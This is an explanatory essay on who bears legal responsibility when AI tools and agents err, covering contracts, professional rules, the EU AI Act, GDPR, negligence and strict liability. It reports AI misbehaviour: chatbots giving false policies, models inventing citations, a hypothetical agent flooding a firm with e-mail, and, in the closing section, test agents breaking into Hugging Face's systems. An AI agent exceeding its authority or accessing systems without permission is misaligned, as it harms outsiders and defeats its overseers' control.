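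An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and it can require a customer to pay for claims against the provider. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes such a clause in Meta's terms for business AI agents. If an agent misstates a shop's refund policy, the shop may have to compensate the buyer and, if the buyer makes a claim against Meta, also pay Meta's legal costs. Whether a court would enforce the clause depends on its wording, the claim and the applicable law.

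A right to reverse transactions, such as the one-week right to cancel that IMDA suggests for purchases by agents, is valuable because the law may not supply one. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that a statute adopted in nearly every US state allows software to form a binding contract without human review. IMDA's paper discusses a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a technical fault led trading software to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the trades were binding because the programmer of the other side's software, whose knowledge it treated as decisive, had not known of any mistake when writing it. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. The software followed fixed rules, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an agent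 built on a language model.

A bank's terms can also assign responsibility. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, describes new terms for online banking at Wells Fargo, a US bank, from 24 November 2026. The bank treats an AI agent's instructions as if the customer had given and approved them, even when the agent exceeds its authority. A customer who withdraws an agent's authority must keep proof, and remains responsible until the bank has been told. The law limits how far a bank can exclude its own liability, and terms for business accounts may differ. If the invoice office's bank had similar terms, somebody would have to notify the bank and keep the evidence, as well as tell the agent to stop. The responsibility table would then need another row for these duties.

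### "Solely responsible"

Contracts can also put responsibility on a customer who has no control over the system. In October 2026 Meta published new Commercial Terms for businesses that use its products. According to National Law Review, customers would be "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with" its AI features and the resulting content.

Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that advertisers were already responsible for what Meta's AI tools produced, but the earlier wording assumed that they had chosen to use the tools. The new clause also covered features that Meta itself switched on. Advertising agencies were complaining at the time that the tools had translated text and added images to live advertisements without anyone asking. A business could therefore have been responsible for a picture it had not requested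 and did not know about.

Meta postponed the terms containing the clause from 30 October to 20 November. Tameez (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, that Meta had then put them off indefinitely. The existing terms remain in force, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (2026).

Milder clauses with the same phrase are already in use. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable, with human review "as appropriate". This arrangement is easier to defend when a manager receives a draft report, because the manager decides whether to send it. But if the company connects the same model to a payment tool, the output may be an instruction to the bank, and nobody can judge it in time unless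 the company has built in a pause. A company that accepts such terms takes on a duty to evaluate the output, and its finance manager then has to assign that duty to somebody with enough time for it.

### Suppliers and others outside the contract

None of these clauses reduces what the office owes Norfield Print. In common law countries, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it or have obligations under it, a rule called privity. Norfield Print never agreed to the provider's disclaimer, so it can still demand its money from the office. But it can't enforce a promise that the provider made to the office, such as a promise to test the agent every month. The people whose data leaked in Alice's case also have no contract with the agent's provider, so they would have to rely on other parts of the law, such as negligence.

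Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer to buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, although the airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because the chatbot was part of its website. When a company loses such a case, its contract with the AI supplier can affect whether it recovers any of the money.

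### Bargaining power and insurance

A small office may be unable to change any of these terms. Meta's proposed terms involved no negotiation or signature. A business accepted them by continuing to use Meta's products and could refuse only by giving up those products for business use, which National Law Review considers unrealistic for most organisations. Meta paused the terms after public criticism, but *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (Manic, 2026) advises businesses not to expect protest to work a second time. IMDA's group expected stronger parties to keep pushing losses onto those with less control. Some countries, including Singapore, limit what a company can disclaim, and the group wanted further study of whether those limits are enough for agents.

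A customer may get better terms by buying results instead of software. Faegre Drinker (2026), a US law firm, suggests that a vendor could run the agent itself and sell the finished work. The invoice office would then pay for correctly processed invoices, and the vendor would remain responsible for the quality of the work, as a bookkeeping firm would. The vendor would probably charge more. At the earlier figure of six to seven missed errors a week, each costing $400, the office loses about $2,600 a week, so it could afford to pay a good deal more if the vendor actually covered those losses.

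If no vendor offers such terms, the office can still choose how much money the agent can access. When a provider will pay no more than $6,000, the manager has reason to set a lower daily spending limit for the agent or to block it from making the largest payments.

Insurance could cover part of the remaining loss, but the manager should describe specific failures to the insurer before relying on a policy. Cover for fraud may not apply if nobody deceived the office and its own software paid the wrong firm. Cover for claims by other people may not include money that the office itself has lost. If the insurer requires a human check, the office should not promise that a clerk reviews every payment when the clerk sees only 30 of the day's 200. IMDA's group left insurance for later study, including how far it could compensate victims quickly and spread the cost among the companies involved.

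## What professional rules require of people who use AI

A contract can settle which company bears a loss, but a software provider's terms can't remove the duties that lawyers, auditors and doctors have to courts, clients and patients. Usually, whoever signs or files a piece of work is professionally responsible for it, however they produced it. The clerks in the invoice office don't belong to a regulated profession, so these rules don't apply to them. But if the finance manager is a chartered accountant, a professional body could discipline the manager for sending out a report without checking it.

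The rule exists partly because a signature is supposed to mean that someone competent to judge the work has done so. Clients rely on this because they usually can't judge the work themselves. The rule also identifies a person whom a regulator can suspend or strike off, unlike a language model, which gives that person a strong reason to check the work. The rule is much older than AI, and senior lawyers have long been responsible for their trainees' research.

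### What lawyers must check

The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, applied its existing model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without appropriate independent checking may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of a small set of contracts and found them accurate can use it to summarise a larger set without reading every contract. Anything that goes to a court needs closer review, including a check of every citation. Managers must set a clear AI policy, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow it. The opinion is advisory, because each state makes and enforces its own rules.

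In the contract example, a lawyer may take responsibility for documents that nobody has read, so the size of the test matters a great deal. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

In England, the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) sets a stricter rule for legal research. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The High Court did not think that asking the tool not to answer when unsure, as a tax tribunal had suggested users do, would materially reduce the risk of errors.

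The judgment covers two cases. In the first, a trainee barrister's written argument for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. The second was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank and a related company. The client had done legal research with AI, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to non-existent cases, including one attributed to the judge who was reading it. Looking up all 45 at five minutes each would have taken less than four hours.

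| Person or body | Part in the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee barrister | Drafted and signed the argument with five fake cases | £2,000 in costs and referral to her regulator |
| Law centre that instructed her | Did not check her citations, and brushed aside the other side's warning | £2,000 in costs |
| Solicitor at the law centre | Approved the reply to that warning | Referral to his regulator |
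| Paralegal | Passed on messages and sent the reply as instructed | Not at fault |
| Client in the bank case | Did the research with AI | No penalty |
| Solicitor in the bank case | Put the client's research before the court | Referral to his regulator |
| Barrister who saw the papers in the bank case | Advised against the application and did not file it | No referral |

The trainee barrister denied using AI. The judge who ordered her to pay costs could not determine whether she had, but he did not need to, because the citations were false and she had signed the document. Whether she had used AI mattered more for contempt of court, which requires that a person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The High Court thought that she had either included the false citations deliberately or lied about using AI, and that either would be contempt. It chose not to start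 proceedings, partly because she was so junior and her supervisors might also have failed in their duties.

The law centre's solicitor had not written the argument, but he had a letter from the other side stating that the cases did not exist, and he approved the barrister's evasive reply after changing only "I" and "me" to "we". From then on he had the information and the power to put things right, which the paralegal, who had only her instructions, did not. The High Court also wants heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that everyone understands these duties, and expects to ask in future cases whether they have.

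### Who pays for fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of such cases. Vaquill AI, a company that blogs about the database, found 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gave a total of 129 in 2025. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. It also includes cases involving people who represent themselves. The seventeenfold rise probably reflects greater use of AI and closer attention by courts as well as carelessness, and it doesn't show what share of filings contain fakes.

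Courts differ in whom they punish. In *Mata v Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the filing. When the court asked to see the cases, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of looking them up. The judge imposed one $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. In *Lacey v State Farm*, a Californian case from 2025, lawyers at K&L Gates failed to check research that another firm had sent them. After the judge queried two citations, they removed those and refiled the brief with about six other AI errors. The judge sanctioned only the firms, which makes sense when several people handle the work and no firm requires anyone to check it.

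More recently, a US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that such lawyers lose their credibility but sometimes win because they were right about the law, so a court can discipline the lawyer without penalizing the client.

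A fine of that size might cost a busy lawyer less than the checking would have, though the damage to the lawyer's reputation is harder to estimate. Some courts now ask for verification in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. It also cites research in which specialist legal research tools gave invented or false answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before they answer. Lawyers who pay for these tools therefore still have to check the cases themselves.

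### Consultants and auditors

Consultants face weaker rules, because they need no licence that a regulator could take away. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm repaid the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic had noticed that the report cited nonexistent publications, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative model. The government department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. That may be so, but readers of the original had no way of knowing which references supported them.

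Even without AI, an audit partner who signs an opinion on a large company's accounts has seen only a small part of its transactions. The partner is responsible for the procedure, including whether the team tested the right things and enough of them, and whether the file contains the evidence. Regulators' guidance on AI follows the same approach. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council issued guidance that works through an example of an AI tool in an audit and explains what the team should document about it. In an accompanying review, the council found that the largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. In the United States, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported in 2024 that audit firms expected employees who used generative AI to remain responsible for the results, and expected supervisors to review that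 work as carefully as any other.

The weakness the British regulator found is serious for a profession that is accountable for its procedures, because a partner can't rely on a tool's track record if the firm has never measured it.

### Physicians and autonomous software

In medicine, responsibility for errors depends on whether a physician interprets the software's output, and the American Medical Association classifies AI software on that basis. A physician who interprets the output is responsible for the resulting decision, as with any other test. The US Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. For example, a radiologist who disagrees with a mark the software made on a scan is responsible for that decision.

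For autonomous systems, the AMA's policy is instead that developers are best placed to manage liability for failures or misdiagnoses and must accept it, for example by carrying medical liability insurance. The AMA wants employers to be liable when they require physicians to use an AI system and so prevent them from reducing its risks. The AMA represents physicians, who would otherwise pay, and its policy isn't law. But its argument is sound when the physician never sees the case and so can't prevent the error.

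### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has been testing software that makes a decision the law reserves for professionals. In January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that state and federal law technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

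The system questions the patient, checks for side effects and interactions, and decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) puts the number of eligible medicines at about 190. It recommends removing the heart drug flecainide and requiring extra questions and regular physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners.

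The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review for prescription renewals issued by an AI system. In Phase 1, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase 2, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and in Phase 3, physicians review only a random sample. Accounts differ on when physicians stop approving renewals in advance. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose renewals physicians review afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a sample of about 10%. Dinsmore's version would be much safer for rarely prescribed drugs, which might hardly appear among the first 250 patients.

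TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the pilot's first five months, all from Phase 1. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, but warns that agreement does not prove safety.

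Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the system would have renewed about 65 prescriptions for which the first physician wanted more information. With a 10% sample, a physician would see six or seven of those, and only after the renewal had gone out. These renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. About three months into the pilot, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but it acknowledged that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Automation bias may also have raised the level of agreement.

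In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, having learned of the agreement only after it was signed. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue Phase 1, but it does not justify Phase 3.

Insurance does not settle who is accountable either. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system, according to Medical Economics (2026). But according to the state's memorandum, the company's terms of service denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a launch price of $4 per renewal, so the cap would normally be $200. Liability insurance pays only what the insured company owes, so a patient bound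 by those terms might have gained little from the policy. The state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment for which physicians can be sued.

The physician who first prescribed the medicine is hard to blame. They may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell them (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The programme has also grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, and Yesil reports that the new uses include initial prescriptions for acne, which, unlike renewals, do not follow an earlier physician's decision.

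### Signing for more than one person can read

The signatory rule fits an assistant well, because the professional sees each suggestion and makes the decision. It also fits a draft if the signatory has the time and skill to check it. The lawyers in the sanctions cases could have found the fakes with a few searches, so holding them responsible was fair. Omissions and bad reasoning are harder to find, and a professional who has one hour to check a document that needs five should ask for more time or decline to sign it.

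The rule protects patients less when professionals approve work in bulk, which can happen without AI. Utah's memorandum describes primary care practices in which a covering clinician approves a queue of refill requests with little individual review. If that clinician approves 200 renewals an hour, at 18 seconds each, a regulator can still discipline the clinician for errors, but the patient gets little of the judgment that the signature is supposed to represent. Adding an AI system that prepares 2,000 renewals would make the problem worse.

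For such work, a professional could adopt a better arrangement from auditing and sign for the procedure instead of pretending to have checked every item. The signed statement would cover what the system may decide, how often it is wrong, how large a sample somebody reads and when to stop. The finance manager could honestly sign such a statement for the 850 payments a week that no clerk examines. In Phase 3 of the Utah pilot, a named physician could do the same for each class of drug, provided the physician had the power to suspend renewals. If no physician will sign on those terms, the state has good reason to stay in Phase 1.

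## What regulation and liability law require

Professional bodies can discipline only their own members, but laws on oversight and liability also apply to ordinary companies, including one that runs an invoice office. Some of these laws require a company to involve a person before anything goes wrong, while others determine who pays after someone is harmed. In liability cases, having a human reviewer may help a company show that it took care, but rarely settles who pays.

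### Oversight of high-risk AI in the EU

The main oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or marks exams, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

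Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

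Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small businesses, whichever is lower).

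Neither article specifies how many errors the person has to catch. Even if a provider supplies a clear display and a stop button, and a deployer appoints a trained employee with the power to use them, that employee might still miss most errors. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a deployer that has tested its employee with planted errors could answer a regulator's questions better than one that has only the employee's job description.

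Software that matches invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but software that uses the same language model to rank job applicants normally would. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence a decision. It never exempts systems that profile people. A company therefore can't take its recruitment software out of the high-risk category just by having a manager sign each rejection.

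### Decisions about individual people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

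In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant might never have received an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

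Suppose an office in the EU buys fraud scores for sole traders and stops dealing with everyone who scores below 40. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the vendor's score could itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though an employee of the office writes the letter. The score is much less likely to count as the decision if staff read each file and often keep traders with low scores. Companies have no rights under Article 22, because the GDPR protects individuals.

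The EU's data protection authorities advise that a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

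A clerk who spends nine seconds approving each payment would satisfy a contract that only requires an employee to approve every payment, but such a brief review would not satisfy the GDPR if the clerk were approving decisions to cut off sole traders. A company that gave the overseer of a high-risk system so little time would also breach Article 26 of the EU AI Act, because the overseer would lack the necessary support. A nominal review may also weaken the company's position in a negligence case, because it shows that somebody thought the payments needed checking.

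### Negligence, step by step

Norfield Print can rely on its contract if the office pays the wrong firm. People who have no contract with the office usually have to rely on the law of negligence. IMDA's paper sets out the requirements, which are broadly the same across common law countries. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a loss that is not too remote.

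These steps work out differently for an assistant, a generative model and an agent. Consider three more errors at the invoice office.

- The company uses the "repairs" code to schedule follow-up inspections. The assistant suggests "stationery" for a repair to the loading-bay door, and the clerk accepts it. Nobody inspects the door, which falls on a visiting driver.
- The finance manager sends the weekly report to an investor who is deciding whether to lend the company money. The draft leaves out the $30,000 dispute. The investor makes the loan and loses part of it.
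- The payment agent tries to obtain a missing delivery record by sending a haulier 40,000 e-mails overnight. The haulier's booking system fails and it loses a day's business. It works for the supplier and has never dealt with the office.

| Step | Wrong suggestion: the driver | Wrong draft: the investor | Wrong action: the haulier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Clear, because companies must take care of their visitors' safety | Likely if the manager knew that the investor would rely on the report for this loan | Doubtful, because the loss is financial and the two firms are strangers |
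| Breach | The clerk had the invoice open, and the company used account codes to plan safety checks | The manager did not compare the draft with the list of disputes | The office set no limit on e-mails |
| Causation | Would an inspection have found the fault? | Would the investor have refused the loan? | The e-mails caused the failure, but whose missing safeguard let the agent send them? |
| Remoteness | Injury is an ordinary result of a missed inspection | The loss must result from what the report left out | Disruption is an ordinary result of mass e-mail |

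The haulier would struggle most to establish a duty of care. English courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, whereas Singapore's courts apply one test to every kind of loss. The haulier might instead sue the agent's provider, which may be best placed to prevent the harm. But IMDA's group also saw a difficulty there, because a duty to everyone the agent might affect would be a duty to the world at large. The counterargument is that providers sell these systems for large-scale use, and people already expect providers to fix security flaws.

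Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done in the defendant's position. The US judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. If there is a 1% chance each year that the agent will swamp another firm's systems and cause a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $500. Setting a limit on e-mails takes half an hour and costs $20, so the office would find it hard to justify having none. Courts treat the formula as a guide and rarely calculate anything. It resembles the earlier test of whether a review pays for itself, except that *L* includes other people's losses as well as the office's own.

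Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises that companies will struggle to justify using an agent in a high-risk setting, such as financial services, with only the developer's basic safeguards. IMDA's group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" for members of the public who use a general-purpose agent.

Causation can be expensive to prove. The haulier may need the provider's private code, and even that may not be enough to explain how the model behaved, because its behaviour also depends on its training data. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could handle this as they handle other technical disputes, while others considered AI far harder than anything courts usually face.

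A claimant who complains that nobody approved the agent's actions has to show that approval would probably have prevented the harm. That would be difficult if reviewers stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The haulier would do better to argue that the office should have set an automatic limit, which would have stopped the e-mails whether or not anyone was paying attention.

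### When an agent does something nobody expected

A deployer may be liable for harm its agent causes even if nobody could have predicted what the agent did. IMDA's paper distinguishes the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner of harm. A company that could foresee a risk to people like the claimant may owe them a duty of care. If it could also foresee the type of harm, such as injury or financial loss, that harm is not too remote. Courts do not generally ask whether the company could have foreseen how the harm came about.

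The classic example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Workers had left a manhole in an Edinburgh street unattended, with paraffin lamps around it, and two boys took one of the lamps to explore the manhole. The lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won.

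IMDA applies the rule to a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial losses. Likewise, the manager may not have foreseen 40,000 e-mails to one haulier, but disruption to other firms is a foreseeable result of letting software send unlimited e-mail.

The type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it happens, as IMDA acknowledges. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), workers at an English factory accidentally let a cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man nearby. The man lost because the Court of Appeal held that his employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption, which it treated as a different kind of accident. A deployer could similarly argue that a crashed booking system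 is different in kind from the wrong payments the deployer had guarded against.

Such arguments may succeed more often as agents become more general, because they can cause types of harm that nobody foresaw. Some of IMDA's group replied that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so whoever uses one has foreseen and accepted the risk. Taken literally, this would make a deployer liable for almost anything its agent did, which comes close to strict liability. It is more reasonable to expect a company that gives an agent a tool to foresee the kinds of damage a careless or dishonest employee could do with it. A deployer that lets an agent send e-mail would then be liable for spam and leaked documents, but perhaps not for an injury caused by a bizarre chain of events.

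### Companies answer for their software

A company usually can't avoid liability by treating its software as a separate person. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, under which a computer program is an instrument of the person using it.

Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind courts, but the law firm Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result.

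California has enacted a similar rule, AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the provision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was partly at fault. In California, the haulier would still have to prove negligence, but the office could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted on its own.

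A vendor may be liable as well as the company that uses its software. Derek Mobley, who says employers turned him down for more than 100 jobs, claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that he could try to prove that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. The alleged agent is Workday itself, so the ruling is consistent with the view that software cannot be a legal agent. In 2025 the court also let Mobley pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

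### Strict liability and the EU's new product rules

Negligence law leaves victims uncompensated when everybody took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove harm and, for products, a defect.

The EU has made producers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI, among those products. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while older products stay under the old rules. National laws may differ a little, and some countries may make manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

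A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after sale. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that appear later if it still controls the product, for instance through software updates. AI providers and companies that substantially modify a system count as manufacturers, but a deployer that only uses the system does not.

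The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

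Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and purely financial losses. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could therefore claim against its provider, but neither the invoice office nor Norfield Print could recover a wrong payment this way.

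Businesses in that position have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Common law countries have older forms of strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English landowner was liable for water that escaped from his reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been negligent. Some members of IMDA's group compared the escape of the water with an agent going beyond its instructions. Others doubted that an agent is dangerous in the sense the rule requires. An agent that can only suggest account codes is clearly not dangerous in that sense, so such a rule would have to depend on what an agent can do.

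### Compensation, exposure and careless use

The main argument for strict liability is that it compensates people who had no say in how anyone used the AI. They would not have to trace an error through the model's training, the agent's design and the customer's settings. Members of IMDA's group who favoured strict liability also expected it to lead providers to define their products more narrowly and build better safeguards.

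Other members feared open-ended liability. An agent's mistake can affect thousands of strangers, while a defective kettle can injure only the people near it, and companies may stay out of a market where they cannot estimate the cost. The group discussed several limits, such as restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or capping the amount. A cap would make the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any loss above it.

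Another objection was that strict liability treats careful companies the same as careless ones. The legal test is the same for both, but careful companies can pay less. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of harm a year, and the provider could reduce that to $30,000 by spending $10,000 on testing. If the provider is liable for all the harm, testing lowers its total cost for the year from $50,000 to $40,000.

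| | Provider's cost without testing | Provider's cost with testing | Harm that victims bear after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $50,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

If courts would treat a failure to test as negligent, the provider saves money by testing under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $30,000. In practice, providers may test less under negligence, because victims often can't prove that a provider was careless.

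Strict liability could also make users careless if they know that somebody else will pay. Courts can partly address this by reducing compensation for claimants whose own fault contributed to their loss, as the EU directive allows. This doesn't deter a careless deployer whose agent harms outsiders, so the deployer needs to remain liable for its own negligence.

The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where an agent injures outsiders or causes them serious damage, since they cannot inspect the agent or bargain over the risk. It is weaker between two companies that can negotiate a price for that risk. As an alternative to full strict liability, IMDA's group considered presumptions like those in the EU directive, which would require the better-informed company to explain what went wrong.

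### Agents that break into other companies' computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to research organisations' reports cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. US hacking laws are hard to apply to such a case. Dickinson Wright explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company may not have known what its agents were doing.

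On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would cover an operator that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Liability would not be strict, because it would depend on knowledge, recklessness and reasonable care.

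Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the senators' bill among proposals on 18 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators would have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring the company to change how it develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

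LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But the state hacking law LASST invokes applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and AB 316 does not prove that OpenAI knew. LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards is therefore important (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

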